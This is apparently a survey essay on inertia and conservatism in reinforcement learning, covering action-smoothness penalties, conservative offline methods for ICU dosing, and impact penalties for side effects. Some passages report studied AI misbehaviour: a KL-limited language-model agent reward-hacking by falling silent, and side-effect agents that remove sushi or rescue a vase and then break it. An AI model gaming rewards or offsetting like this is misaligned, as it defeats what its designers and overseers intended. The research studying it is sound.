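The size of a change means little when the options are separate, such as keeping lane, changing lane or braking. The Policy Inertia Controller, from *Addressing Action Oscillations through Learning Policy Inertia*, handles such cases by mixing an ordinary policy with a tendency to repeat:

π(·|s_t, a_{t−1}) = w·δ(a_{t−1}) + (1 − w)·π_core(·|s_t)

Here δ(a_{t−1}) puts all the probability on the previous action, π_core is the ordinary policy, and w is a number between 0 and 1. If the core policy would repeat the last action 30 per cent of the time and w is 0.8, the mixture repeats it 86 per cent of the time. A second network sets w at each step from the current state and the last action. In one overtaking task, it gave a high w when the core policy favoured a pointless move to the right, and a low w when the car needed to move left.

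The paper proves that for any core policy, some choice of w gives a mixture that switches no more often and earns no less reward. This guarantee is weak, since w = 0 everywhere satisfies it. The experiments provide stronger evidence, because switching fell with almost no loss of performance. Forcing w above a high minimum reduced switching further but lowered performance. Unlike the methods above, the controller has no penalty for switching. It trains on the same objective as the core policy, so it learns to persist where doing so does not hurt performance.

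### Smoothing the value estimate

Lee, Kwak and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stabilizing the Q-Gradient Field for Policy Smoothness in Actor-Critic Methods* that all penalties on the actor treat a symptom of a problem in the critic. The actor learns to choose the action with the highest Q(s, a), the critic's estimate of value. If that action differs between two nearly identical states, the actor will learn to act differently in them.

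The argument is short for one state variable and one action. At the peak, a*, the slope of Q with respect to the action is zero. Requiring it to stay zero as the state changes gives

da*/ds = −Q_sa / Q_aa

where Q_sa is how fast that slope shifts with the state and Q_aa is the curvature of the peak. If Q_sa is 2 and the curvature is −4, the best action moves by 0.5 for each unit of state. If the peak is nearly flat, with a curvature of −0.1, it moves by 20. This is the continuous version of the near-tie between two actions worth 5.00 and 5.01.

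The PAVE method adds three terms to the critic's training. Two keep the slope from shifting, one under random noise in the state and one between successive states, and the third keeps the peak curved. With the TD3 training algorithm, PAVE was the smoothest method on all six simulated tasks. On Walker, a two-legged robot, the return (total reward) also rose, from 4,834 to 5,563. With another algorithm, SAC, PAVE was the smoothest on only two of the six. The mathematics is only a guide, because it assumes a properly curved peak, and on five of the tasks ordinary critics had one in only 14 to 47 per cent of visited states.

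### Temporal and spatial smoothness

CAPS has two terms because a policy can be smooth in one sense and rough in the other. Temporal smoothness means that the action changes little from one state to the next as the system runs. Spatial smoothness means that the action changes little between any two similar states, including states that differ in ways the system would not produce by itself. A thermostat might behave steadily while a room warms slowly from 18 to 20 degrees, but if its sensor starts to flicker by half a degree, the readings will jump in ways a real room's temperature does not, and the thermostat may respond erratically.

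For small changes,

change in action ≈ sensitivity × (real change in state + change in sensor noise)

In a simulator with perfect sensors, readings change only when the machine's state changes, so temporal smoothness is enough. On a physical machine, sensor noise also shifts the readings in arbitrary directions. The drone experiments fit this explanation. Controllers with only the temporal term had a roughness of 0.056 in simulation and 1.10 in flight, about 20 times as much. With both terms, roughness rose from 0.021 to 0.16.

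It therefore seemed that a temporal penalty had to have a spatial one beside it. In October 2026, *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning* proved that the temporal penalty does part of the spatial work. Let L_T be the average squared difference between the actions in a state and in the next state. Let L_S be the average squared difference between the actions in two states, u and v, drawn independently from those that lead to the same next state. Then

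L_S ≤ 2L_T

The temporal penalty pulls the actions in u and v towards the action in their shared next state, so they end up near each other. Suppose the doses in two equally likely states are 3 and 5, and both states lead to one where the dose is 4. Each dose is 1 away from 4, so L_T is 1. Two independent draws pick the same state half the time, with a squared difference of 0, and different states half the time, with a squared difference of 4. L_S is therefore 2, the largest it can be when L_T is 1. If the next dose is 6 instead, L_T rises to 5 while L_S stays at 2. In general, L_T equals half of L_S plus the squared distance between the average earlier action and the next one. That squared distance can't be negative, so L_S is at most twice L_T.

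The theorem covers only states that share a next state, so it does not show that a policy will ignore all sensor noise. The paper also hypothesises that neighbouring states in physical systems usually have next states in common, and it tested this by adding noise to trained policies' observations. A temporal penalty alone made the policies about as insensitive to this noise as several explicitly spatial methods did, except on one combination of task and algorithm. The effect should be weakest where similar states lead to very different next states.

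### Returns and roughness

The method built on this theorem, CATS, uses the squared temporal penalty alone and raises its weight steadily during training. Its tests measure roughness with a formula from Mysore and colleagues:

(2 / n f_s) Σ M_i f_i

The formula splits the sequence of actions into n frequencies f_i, multiplies each frequency by its strength M_i, and adds up the results. The term f_s is the rate at which the policy acts. The literature calls this a smoothness score, though higher values mean rougher control. The score combines size and speed, so a tremor of size 1 at ten cycles a second contributes as much as a swing of size 10 at one cycle a second. It therefore cannot show whether a policy makes many small changes or fewer large ones.

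The table shows average results over ten training runs with PPO, a standard training algorithm. Ant simulates a four-legged walking robot, and LunarLander simulates a spacecraft landing.

| Method | Ant: return | Ant: roughness | LunarLander: return | LunarLander: roughness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO alone | 1411 | 1.464 | 221.2 | 0.209 |
| CAPS | 1873 | 1.222 | 205.6 | 0.214 |
| L2C2 (original) | 1262 | 1.515 | 208.2 | 0.211 |
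| Grad-CAPS | 2354 | 1.180 | 218.1 | 0.215 |
| ASAP | 2807 | 1.111 | 190.9 | 0.213 |
| LipsNet++ | 2297 | 0.266 | 134.5 | 0.144 |
| CATS | 2973 | 0.127 | 227.2 | 0.194 |

On Ant, adding CATS to PPO removed 91 per cent of the roughness and more than doubled the return. PPO alone was a weak starting point, since SAC without any smoothing had a return of 3,656. But CATS also raised SAC's return, to 4,251, and cut its roughness to about a quarter. The comparison between methods is uneven because CATS and LipsNet++ had the same tuning budget on these tasks, while the others ran with settings taken from the ASAP study.

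On LunarLander, LipsNet++ cut roughness by 31 per cent but lost 39 per cent of the return. The CATS paper argues that this is because a limit on sensitivity in every direction also blocks changes the task needs, whereas a temporal penalty restrains the policy only along the path it follows. A comparison at matched levels of roughness on Hopper (a one-legged robot) and Walker supports this explanation. The methods earned similar returns under moderate smoothing, but the temporal penalty preserved much more of the return under strong smoothing.

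The timing of the penalty also matters. SAC on Ant scored 2,572 when the penalty had its full weight from the start, compared with 3,656 with no smoothing.

In physical tests on a Franka robot arm, with policies trained in simulation, smoothness helped most when the task required holding still. In one task the arm had to bring its tip to within 10 centimetres of a target and keep it there for a second. The PPO policy had always managed this in simulation but succeeded on only 3 of 36 real targets, because the arm swung around them. CAPS succeeded on 18 and CATS on 26. Within 5 centimetres every method did poorly, with 1 success for PPO, none for CAPS and 6 for CATS. In a second task the arm only had to put down a cube. PPO succeeded in 4 of 10 attempts, CAPS in 6 and CATS in 5, differences too small to mean much.

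### When the charge backfires

Penalizing action changes in the reward can make oscillation worse. *Addressing Action Oscillations through Learning Policy Inertia* reports a test in which each action change reduced the reward by 0.05 points. In a driving task called Two-Way, the penalty reduced switching for every algorithm. In Intersection, where the car rarely receives any reward, the penalty was counterproductive.

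The paper only conjectures why. Where rewards are rare, the penalty may dominate what the policy learns from and trap it in poor behaviour before it discovers the goal. For example, if reaching the goal earns 1 point and each switch loses 0.05, twenty switches cancel the reward. A reward for survival is also sparse, since it comes once, at the end of a patient's stay. A plain penalty on dose changes might therefore fail in a hospital even if the designer had found the right size for it.

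This objection concerns how to apply the penalty and leaves open whether change has a cost. CAPS and its successors mostly avoid the objection because they apply the penalty directly to the network. They still have to balance the penalty against the reward, as the failure of the full-weight penalty on Ant shows.

### Jitter as a training artefact

A deeper objection is that many of the action changes these methods remove serve no purpose. Mysore and colleagues built a tracking task so simple that the best policy is obvious. If the target is 3 units away, the policy should move 3 units. Standard algorithms instead learned something close to on-off control, pushing hard one way and then hard the other, even though the ideal response was smooth. CAPS brought the policy much closer to the ideal.

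Shin, Cha and colleagues (2025) point out in *Spectral Normalization for Lipschitz-Constrained Policies on Learning Humanoid Locomotion* that many simulators put no limit on a motor's torque (turning force) or speed of response. A policy trained in such a simulator can come to rely on abrupt changes that no real motor could carry out. A smoothness penalty compensates for these missing limits, so a more realistic simulator would reduce the need for it.

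If smoothness were a separate good that the reward missed, smoother policies should usually earn less reward. CAPS, Grad-CAPS and ASAP each earned slightly less with SAC on Ant than SAC did alone. But with PPO on Ant, five of the six methods earned more than PPO alone, CATS earned more with both algorithms, and the Policy Inertia Controller lost almost no reward on its own tasks. PAVE made policies smoother without penalising their actions. These results are useful to engineers but are poor evidence about what experts value, because a method that fixes a training error would work equally well whether or not people cared about gradual change.

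The drone figures show both effects. Mysore and colleagues also flew a conventional PID controller, a type engineers have used for decades. It drew 8.07 amps and had an error of 5.01 degrees per second. That was almost 15 amps less than Neuroflight, with slightly better accuracy, so most of Neuroflight's extra current did not improve its accuracy. The step from PID to CAPS looks more like a real trade-off, since CAPS drew 3.2 amps less but its error was 4.3 degrees per second higher. Some of that lost accuracy must have a cause other than smoothness, because controllers with only the temporal term drew 7.59 amps, close to PID, yet had an error of 7.82 degrees per second.

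The engineers in this example care about current, heat and wear, and changes of command matter because they tend to cause them. A designer who can measure these effects could penalize them directly. The policy could then change its action without penalty whenever doing so wasted no power, whereas a penalty on change itself would apply even then.

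## The view that untested behaviour is risky: staying close to what experts did

A nurse might raise a dose in small steps even if changing it carried no penalty of its own. She does not know exactly how this patient will respond, and the more of the drug she gives, the more the outcome depends on that response. On this view, anyone who wants the right blood pressure and is unsure how to reach it has a reason to make small changes, so inertia is not a separate preference that the reward function left out.

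### Doing less when the effect is uncertain

The economist William Brainard proved this intuition in 1967 for a central bank deciding how far to move when it is unsure how strongly its instruments work. To explain the result, the Banque de France quotes a medical comparison by Jerome Powell, who as chair of the US Federal Reserve advised starting with "a somewhat smaller dose" when a medicine's potency is uncertain.

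Suppose a patient's blood pressure is g below target, and each unit of a drug raises it by an uncertain amount with mean k and standard deviation σ. After a dose of a units, the remaining gap averages g − ka and has variance σ²a². The expected square of the gap is therefore

(g − ka)² + σ²a²

Setting the derivative with respect to a to zero gives −2k(g − ka) + 2σ²a = 0, so the best dose is

a = kg / (k² + σ²)

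With no uncertainty, the best dose is g/k, the full correction. Otherwise it is k²/(k² + σ²) of the full correction, which is 80 per cent when σ is half of k and 50 per cent when σ equals k. If the pressure is 20 points too low and a unit of the drug raises it by 2 points on average, the full correction is 10 units. The best dose is then 8 units if σ is 1, and 5 units if σ is 2.

The term σ²a² has the same form as a squared penalty on changing the dose. If σ equals k and the response is redrawn at every step, a dose moving toward 8 goes on average to 4, then 6, then 7, the same path that a change penalty of λ = 1 produced. *Partial Adjustment As Optimal Response in a Dynamic Brainard Model* extends Brainard's result to decisions over time and finds that gradual adjustment is optimal in general.

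The nurse's second step can help distinguish the two explanations. If changing the dose has a real drawback, it remains at the second step, but by then she may know how the patient responds. If the patient's sensitivity is fixed and the monitor is accurate, the first step reveals that sensitivity and the second can close the whole gap. An average patient's dose then goes to 4 and straight to 8. Steps that grow once the response is known are a sign that ignorance kept the first one small, while steps that stay small suggest that change has a drawback or that the patient's response keeps shifting.

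The result is also less robust than it looks. According to *The Implications of Uncertainty for Monetary Policy* (1999), the central banker Alan Blinder thought it extremely wise to work out the right response without uncertainty and then do less, but he admitted that the advice is not robust. The formula shows some of the reasons. Uncertainty about the gap, rather than the drug's effect, adds a constant to the expected miss and does not change the best dose. If patients who are further below target than they appear also respond more strongly to the drug, the best dose rises and can exceed the full correction. Squaring the miss also treats too much and too little as equally bad, but when blood pressure is collapsing, too little may be far worse, and the same uncertainty can then justify a larger dose.

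### Why rare actions look too good

The nurse's problem is worse for a policy learned from records, because training tends to pick the actions whose effects are least certain. Suppose the usual dose is worth 5 points and a rare dose is really worth 4, but there are so few records of the rare dose that its estimate is equally likely to be 3 points too high or 3 too low. The policy keeps to the usual dose if the estimate is 1 and switches if it is 7. On average the policy appears to be worth 6 points but is really worth 4.5, even though the estimate for each dose was right on average.

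An offline learner cannot correct its estimate for a rare dose by trying it. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trace errors in such estimates to how the critic learns. Its estimate for one action depends partly on its estimate for the policy's next action, which the records may hardly contain. An error about a rare dose therefore spreads to the estimates for the decisions that lead up to it.

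Reweighting the records, the other common way to estimate a policy's value, is also unreliable for rare actions. Aouali (2026) explains in *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* that the few records of such an action get very large weights, so the estimate varies widely from one sample to the next.

### Charging for distance from practice

One remedy is to subtract a charge for departing from the behaviour policy:

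J(π) − τ E[ Σ KL(π ‖ π_β) ]

The sum runs over time steps, and τ sets the price. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another:

KL(π ‖ π_β) = Σ π(a|s) log( π(a|s) / π_β(a|s) )

Here the sum is over actions, and the penalty is measured in nats. A policy that gives each dose as often as doctors do has a penalty of zero. The penalty is 0.69 nats for always giving a dose that doctors choose half the time, 4.6 nats for always giving one that they choose 1 per cent of the time, and infinite for giving one that they never choose.

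*Provable Benefits of Regularization (2026)* sets out the known solution to this problem. The best policy multiplies each of the doctors' probabilities by a factor that grows with the action's value, and rescales the results to add up to 1:

π(a|s) ∝ π_β(a|s) · exp( Q(s,a) / τ )

Suppose doctors give a low dose 99 per cent of the time and a high dose 1 per cent, and the critic's value estimate is 3 points higher for the high dose. The policy then gives the high dose 17 per cent of the time with τ = 1, and 80 per cent with τ = 0.5. The larger τ is, the larger the gap in estimated value must be before the policy favours an action the doctors rarely took. An action they never took keeps a probability of zero, whatever its estimated value.

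As τ grows, the policy approaches behaviour cloning, which simply imitates the records. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends comparing any offline method with cloning first, since a more elaborate algorithm that cannot beat it may be fitting errors in its value estimates. *Reinforcement Learning: From Algorithms To Foundation Models* (2026) reports that cloning does about as well as many popular offline methods when the model is flexible enough to represent several distinct habits instead of blending them together. But according to *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026), cloning often cannot do better than the people it copies, which is a serious drawback when they were not experts.

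### Conservative Q-learning

Kumar and colleagues put the caution into the critic instead. Their method, conservative Q-learning or CQL, trains the critic to minimise

α E[ log Σ exp Q(s,a) − E_β Q(s,a) ] + ½ E[ (Q(s,a) − y)² ]

The logarithm of the sum over actions is close to the highest value in a state, so minimising it lowers the estimated values of the actions that look best. E_β is an average over the actions in the records, and because it is subtracted, minimising the whole expression raises their values. In the last term, y is the usual training target (the reward plus the discounted value of what follows), which ties the estimates to the recorded outcomes. The weight α sets the strength of the first part.

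A simpler version, which uses the policy's own average in place of the logarithm, shows how much each action loses. Setting the derivative to zero gives

Q(s,a) = y − α( π(a|s) / π_β(a|s) − 1 )

Suppose α = 1 and a policy chooses equally often between two doses, while doctors give the first 5 per cent of the time and the second 95 per cent. The first dose's value drops by 9 points, and the second's rises by about half a point. The average deduction over the policy's choices is 4.3 points, and it would be zero if the policy matched the doctors. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning (2021)* identifies this average as another standard measure of distance between policies, the chi-squared divergence. CQL therefore also penalises distance from practice, through its value estimates.

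Kumar and colleagues prove that, with a large enough α, the estimated value of the policy is no higher than its true value. The α needed shrinks as records accumulate, as it should if ignorance is the reason for caution. But the deduction depends only on how often doctors choose a dose. If they choose it 5 per cent of the time, the deduction is the same after a million records as after a hundred, unless the designer lowers α. With a fixed α, the method therefore penalises rarely chosen actions even when their effects are well known. Levine and colleagues note that the method also tends to underestimate values.

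Wanjari (2026), in *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment*, tried a more direct measure of ignorance. His method, Geo-IQL, reduces the reward of each recorded decision according to its average distance from the ten most similar ones, but leaves rewards unchanged for the 30 per cent of decisions in the densest regions. Geo-IQL builds on IQL (implicit Q-learning), which estimates values only for actions in the records. The table shows average scores over five runs on simulated robots, where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is an expert's.

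| Robot | Cloning | CQL | IQL | Geo-IQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 27.7 | 45.4 | 43.7 | 42.5 |
| Hopper | 51.9 | 82.6 | 80.1 | 98.9 |
| Walker2d | 43.2 | 78.3 | 80.2 | 82.1 |

The records in these tests came from a policy that was still learning, so they contain many bad actions to avoid. Hospital records come from trained doctors and probably leave less room for easy improvement. Newer conservative methods still do well on such robots, and *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning (2026)* reports scores that match or beat those of several other methods.

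In such comparisons, researchers often choose a method's settings by trying out its policies in the simulator. A hospital cannot do the same, because it would have to test different values of α on its patients. *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning (2025)* points out that researchers may not report this tuning.

### Asking for evidence before a change

A third approach keeps the present policy until the data justify a replacement. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, applied it to the insulin that a person with type 1 diabetes injects before meals. The main danger is hypoglycaemia, or low blood sugar. Their algorithm looks for a better dosing rule subject to

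Pr( g ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δ

where g is the expected increase in hypoglycaemia over the starting rule and δ is the acceptable chance of getting this wrong. Statistical tests turn the records into a bound on that chance. If no candidate passes, the person carries on with the starting rule.

This takes time because the margin of error shrinks slowly as data accumulate. If we score each day from 0 to 1 for hypoglycaemia and average the scores, Hoeffding's inequality, one of the tools Thomas and colleagues used, gives a 95 per cent margin of 0.13 after 90 days and 0.09 after 180. The margins are wider still for a rule that the person has never followed.

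Over 200 trials in a detailed simulator of human metabolism, the algorithm never chose a rule that increased hypoglycaemia, and it could find improvements with three to six months of data. A standard algorithm always changed the rule and often increased hypoglycaemia, even though its reward function penalised it.

This method does not favour small changes, since the new rule can differ from the old one by any amount once the evidence is strong enough. It is the purest form of the argument from ignorance, because it restrains change only while there is doubt about the new rule. But the guarantee covers only harms that somebody has specified, and Thomas and colleagues say that their framework does not deal with harms the user never considered.

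### What conservative policies recommend

*Evaluating Offline Reinforcement Learning for Vasopressor Management in the ICU* (Chun, 2026) compared these ideas on the records of 54,551 intensive care stays, divided into one-hour steps. Cloning and CQL hardly differed from the doctors. The doctors' average dose level was 0.76, the clone's was 0.77 and CQL's was 0.76. A third method, batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), picks the dose with the highest estimated value from those that doctors are reasonably likely to give in the same state. Its average dose level was 2.10.

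BCQ recommended only doses that doctors sometimes give to similar patients, yet its average dose was nearly three times theirs. A policy that is "conservative" in this sense can still choose high doses much more often than doctors do. If doctors give a high dose to one in five similar patients, for example, the policy can give it to all five.

On one estimate of value, cloning scored −98.0, CQL −97.7 and BCQ −107.0, but the margins of error overlapped, so Chun could not establish which policy was best. So CQL avoided wild recommendations mostly by reproducing what the doctors did, and any gain over them was too small to detect.

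Wanjari's sepsis results suggest the same thing. IQL agreed with the clinicians' choice 69 per cent of the time and was slightly worse than them by its own value estimates. Geo-IQL agreed 64 per cent of the time and was slightly better than them, though again by its own estimates. Its vasopressor doses were somewhat further from the clinicians' than IQL's were.

An older experiment suggests trusting a learned policy only for some patients. Raghu, Komorowski and Singh (2018), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, started from a clone of the doctors' policy and improved it in small updates to keep it close to the original. They then tried using the doctors' policy for some patients, chosen by an organ failure score. The best mixture used the learned policy only for patients of medium severity and had an estimated value of 12.1, compared with 10.8 for the learned policy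 alone and 10.2 for the doctors' policy. A second estimator gave the same order, but a third gave all the policies almost equal values.

Raghu and colleagues explain that their model of patients was less accurate at the extremes, and that doctors varied their treatment more in the middle range. That variation provides evidence about the alternatives. A drawback of mixing policies is that the dose may jump when a patient's score crosses a threshold and one policy replaces another.

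### How clinicians respond to the advice

Closeness to practice also affects whether clinicians follow the advice. Clinicians commenting on AI recommendations for antibiotic doses often judged them by how far they were from their own choice. One was more willing to accept a dose that differed only slightly from their own, and another expected to settle about halfway between their dose and the AI's. But some preferred the AI's lower dose because it might spare the kidneys, and others kept to their own because they meant to start aggressively and watch the patient closely.

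Choosing a dose halfway between the doctor's and the AI's gives the same weighted average as a penalty on change of λ = 1. This may be sensible if the doctor and the AI have different information. But when the AI's policy is far from the doctor's practice, the resulting dose is neither the doctor's preference nor the AI's recommendation, and no one has evaluated it.

In experiments, doctors do change their prescriptions in response to advice. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, asked 86 intensive care doctors to prescribe doses for written cases. Advice from the AI Clinician shifted prescriptions by 90 ml of fluid an hour and 0.05 micrograms of vasopressor per kilogram a minute, compared with doctors who saw the same cases without advice. Showing doctors what colleagues had prescribed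 had a slightly smaller effect, which was not statistically significant. Prescriptions became more varied when the advice was above the usual dose and less varied when it was below. Perhaps doctors agree more readily on treating less than on treating more, though the study did not record their reasoning.

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* describes a physical simulation of a ward in which doctors changed their prescription in 46 per cent of 228 trials after seeing the AI's suggestion. Their initial doses varied widely, even though the doctors had identical information. A designer who wants a policy to stay close to practice therefore has to decide which doctors' practice to use as the reference.

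### Closeness without smoothness

That variety also means a policy can match the experts without acting smoothly. Suppose one doctor keeps every patient on a dose of 2 and another keeps similar patients on 6. If the state leaves out the previous dose, the records show only that doctors give 2 half the time and 6 half the time. A clone that draws from those proportions at every step has zero divergence from the behaviour policy, yet it changes the dose by 4 at half of all steps. Adding the previous dose to the state would fix this example, because the clone could then learn that doctors keep patients on the same dose.

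A conservative critic does not guarantee smoothness either. Chun found that CQL's choices were more sensitive than the clone's to changes in blood pressure, although the average doses were nearly identical.

Small permitted departures can also add up. Suppose doctors usually continue whatever dose a patient is already on, and a policy may exceed their choice by 5 per cent. At the next step, doctors would continue the higher dose, and the policy may add another 5 per cent. After 14 steps the dose has almost doubled, though no single recommendation strayed far from practice. A limit on each step therefore needs either a limit on the total change or a reference that does not move with the policy.

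### Mistakes that doctors share

If doctors as a group make a mistake, a policy that stays close to their behaviour repeats it. Festor and colleagues found that doctors often gave no vasopressor to patients with very low blood pressure, which may be such a mistake. Penalising the policy for diverging from doctors would discourage it from giving those patients a vasopressor, because doctors seldom did.

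In a larger study, *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) learned a rule for when to add vasopressin to norepinephrine. The study covered 14,453 patients from 232 hospitals. According to a summary by the physician Lesnick, 87 per cent of patients would have received vasopressin under the rule, whereas doctors gave it to 31 per cent. It would also have been started at a norepinephrine dose of 0.20 instead of 0.37. Patients whose treatment agreed with the rule had lower odds of dying in hospital (adjusted odds ratio 0.81).

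This does not prove that the rule is better, since doctors who followed it may have differed in other ways. In CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, the critical-care director Natalie Achamallah cautions that the study does not show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do. But the case does show that an unusual policy need not be untested. Nearly a third of the patients received vasopressin, so a policy that used it much more often would be far from usual practice but could still draw on a good deal of evidence about the drug's effects. A heavy penalty for diverging from what clinicians did would have hidden this option.

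### Staying close to an imitator

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) raise a more basic objection in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*. Developers train language models to imitate human text and then improve them by reinforcement learning, often with a KL penalty for moving away from the imitator. The penalty is meant to prevent reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in a way its designers did not want. But it measures the model's distance from the imitator rather than from the people being imitated, which is the distance that matters.

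A policy can be close to an imitator of people and still be far from the people themselves. In a new situation, a calibrated imitator assigns some probability to actions no person would take, because there is too little evidence to rule them out. Suppose people never take a certain action and the imitator gives it a probability of one in a thousand. A policy identical to the imitator has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the people.

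Cohen and colleagues prove that an ideal imitator leaves an opening of this kind. Two theories about the person who supplied the data fit every record equally well. In the first, she always behaves normally. In the second, she behaves normally until some event that has never happened before, and from then on does whatever earns the most reward. The imitator can give the first more weight only because it is simpler, so if the second takes 20 more bits to write as a program, it keeps about a millionth of the first one's weight. A policy that acts out the second theory after the event then incurs a total penalty of at most about 20 bits, or 14 nats, however long it continues. More data hardly helps, because simple unprecedented events keep occurring.

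Their experiment used the language model Mixtral as the imitator. An agent played a teacher in a written conversation and earned reward when the student's replies had a positive tone. It could diverge from the imitator by a total of 10 or 20 nats over a conversation of 256 tokens (pieces of words). With 20 nats, the agent learned to write nothing. The student then also fell silent, and its empty replies counted as neutral, which reliably earned the agent half the maximum reward. Starting the silence used most of the divergence budget, and continuing it used almost none. Another model compared transcripts and rated the original imitator above the 20-nat agent 89 per cent of the time.

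Cohen and colleagues also lengthened the conversation without raising the divergence budget. The average divergence per token fell, but silence was as common as before with a budget of 10 nats and more common with 20. They conclude that developers should monitor the total divergence rather than the average per token. In medical treatment, a low average can similarly hide one early switch to a plan that no doctor would choose.

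The theory concerns an idealised imitator that nobody can build. The argument also requires the strategies with the highest reward to be simple. The experiment did not test this, although silence happened to be both simple and rewarded.

As a remedy, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do*, propose an imitator that keeps a set of plausible theories about the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If one plausible theory gives an action zero probability, so does the imitator. The probabilities may then add up to less than 1, and the agent asks for help with the remaining probability. Cohen and colleagues sum up the change as replacing "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do". No one yet knows how to compute this efficiently, and the 2025 version of the paper still presents it as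 a theoretical alternative.

In a forum discussion of the paper by Cohen and colleagues, one reader doubted that imitation is the weakest part of the approach. If a situation is familiar enough to predict what would earn reward, the reader argued, it is probably familiar enough to predict normal behaviour. Another replied that reward can be predicted in a wider range of situations. A person can recognise that a cure for malaria is good even if she would never have thought of the steps that led to it. The main drawback of staying close to what experts did is therefore that it rules out unfamiliar ways of reaching familiar goals along with the dangerous ones. Another suggestion was to check that a policy looks normal at several scales, in summary as well as token by token, which might catch a conversation made of silence.

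Later work has applied some of the caution to the reward instead of the policy. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF (2025)* trained a reward model to give low scores to responses it might be overrating. The KL penalty improved results considerably with an ordinary reward model, but the policy did better without it when the reward model was pessimistic. *From Curiosity to Caution (2026)* applies the same idea to picking the best of several outputs by lowering the scores of unfamiliar ones, and proves a benefit in a simplified setting. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (2026)* notes that some developers have dropped the KL penalty altogether. If departures are risky because their outcomes are unknown, penalising uncertain value estimates addresses that problem more directly than penalising differences from people, and it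 leaves the policy free to differ where the evidence is good.

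## The view that side effects matter: penalties on impact

On the third view of inertia, experts leave things alone because somebody may care about them, and a learned policy should disturb the world no more than its task requires. Unlike the risk of untested actions, the problem of unwanted side effects remains even when an agent predicts every result correctly. *Learning preferences by looking at the world* (Shah and Krasheninnikov, 2019) describes a robot that takes the shortest way to a door even though it knows this will break a vase. More data about vases would not help, since the robot lacks only knowledge of what people want.

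### What the present state reveals

People have already arranged most places where an agent will work. If a room suits its owner, most ways of changing it will make it worse, so Shah and Krasheninnikov conclude that doing nothing will often, though not always, be one of the agent's better options.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) formalize this idea in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*. They give three reasons why the course of events without the agent carries information about human preferences. People have improved the present state, they will probably go on improving it, and their preferences evolved to fit their surroundings. Humans evolved to want oxygen, for example, because it was already in the air.

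They then compare the baseline value, which is what people get if nobody deploys the agent, with the "orthogonal value", which is what people would get from a course of events unrelated to their preferences. In a 48-by-48 grid where a person has been moving towards a favourite square, the baseline value is about 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from the good starting position and 3.7 from the person's expected progress. The orthogonal value is 0. The grid illustrates the argument but is not evidence for it, because the gap follows from the assumption that people usually improve things. Their other example, from the building game Minecraft, is more intuitive. A random arrangement of a billion blocks will almost never contain a city.

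The danger also depends on the agent's ability. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) contrasts an untrained humanoid robot, which falls over and leaves the world much as it was, with a superintelligent robot that has an arbitrary goal and might rearrange everything. The case for limiting impact is therefore strongest for agents that are good at getting what their reward function specifies.

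### Reward minus deviation

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, express the usual method as a reward with a penalty:

r(s_t, a_t) − λ · d(s_{t+1}, s′_{t+1})

As before, d is the distance from the baseline state s′, and λ sets how heavily that distance is penalised. The designer has to choose a baseline and a measure of deviation, and can choose them separately.

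A penalty is more flexible than a ban. An agent banned from doing anything irreversible could not make an omelette, because it would have to break eggs. With a penalty of 3 points for breaking either a vase or some eggs, an agent will walk round the vase if the detour loses it 1 point, but will still break the eggs if the omelette earns 10.

### Three baselines

If the baseline is the starting state, the obvious choice, the agent can be penalised for changes that would have happened without it. Krakovna and colleagues built a small simulated restaurant in which a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer. The agent only has to reach a goal square, and can do so just as quickly without touching the sushi. Agents penalised for deviating from the starting state took the sushi off the belt under both measures of deviation described below, because the customer eating it would have been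 an irreversible change.

The inaction baseline removes this incentive by comparing the current state of the world with the state it would be in now if the agent had never acted. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent isn't penalised for the meal. But this baseline can cause problems when the task is to prevent something. In a second test, a vase was about to fall off the belt, and the agent earned 50 points for rescuing it. Without the agent the vase would have broken, so an intact vase counts as a deviation at every later step. Under several versions of the penalty, the agent rescued the vase, collected the reward, and then put the vase back on the belt to break, which researchers call offsetting.

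The stepwise inaction baseline is the state that would have followed if the agent had skipped only its latest action. Once the agent has rescued the vase, the rescue is part of the new baseline, so the agent gains nothing by breaking the vase. But comparing only the next states misses delayed effects. If an agent places a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole one step later, and by the time it falls, the fall is part of the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues therefore simulate further into the future, with and without the action, keeping the agent idle afterwards. The vase breaks only in the simulation where the agent put it on the belt, so the agent is penalised for that action.

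This correction also removes some useful offsetting. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, discuss an agent that opens the front door to go shopping and lets in a wind that will knock over a vase. The simulation assumes that the agent does nothing after opening the door, so the agent is penalised for the broken vase whether or not it shuts the door. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, suggest a compromise in which the agent plans several steps at once and compares the whole plan with doing nothing over the same period. The agent then has a reason to shut the door, but no reason to reverse changes made long ago that other people may have planned around. The penalty would still miss harm that appears after the period ends.

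### Relative reachability

The simplest measure of deviation is how hard it would be for the agent to return to the baseline. But this measure gives any irreversible act the maximum penalty, so once an agent has broken one vase, the penalty gives it no further reason to spare the others.

Krakovna and colleagues' alternative, relative reachability, counts how many other states the agent has put out of reach:

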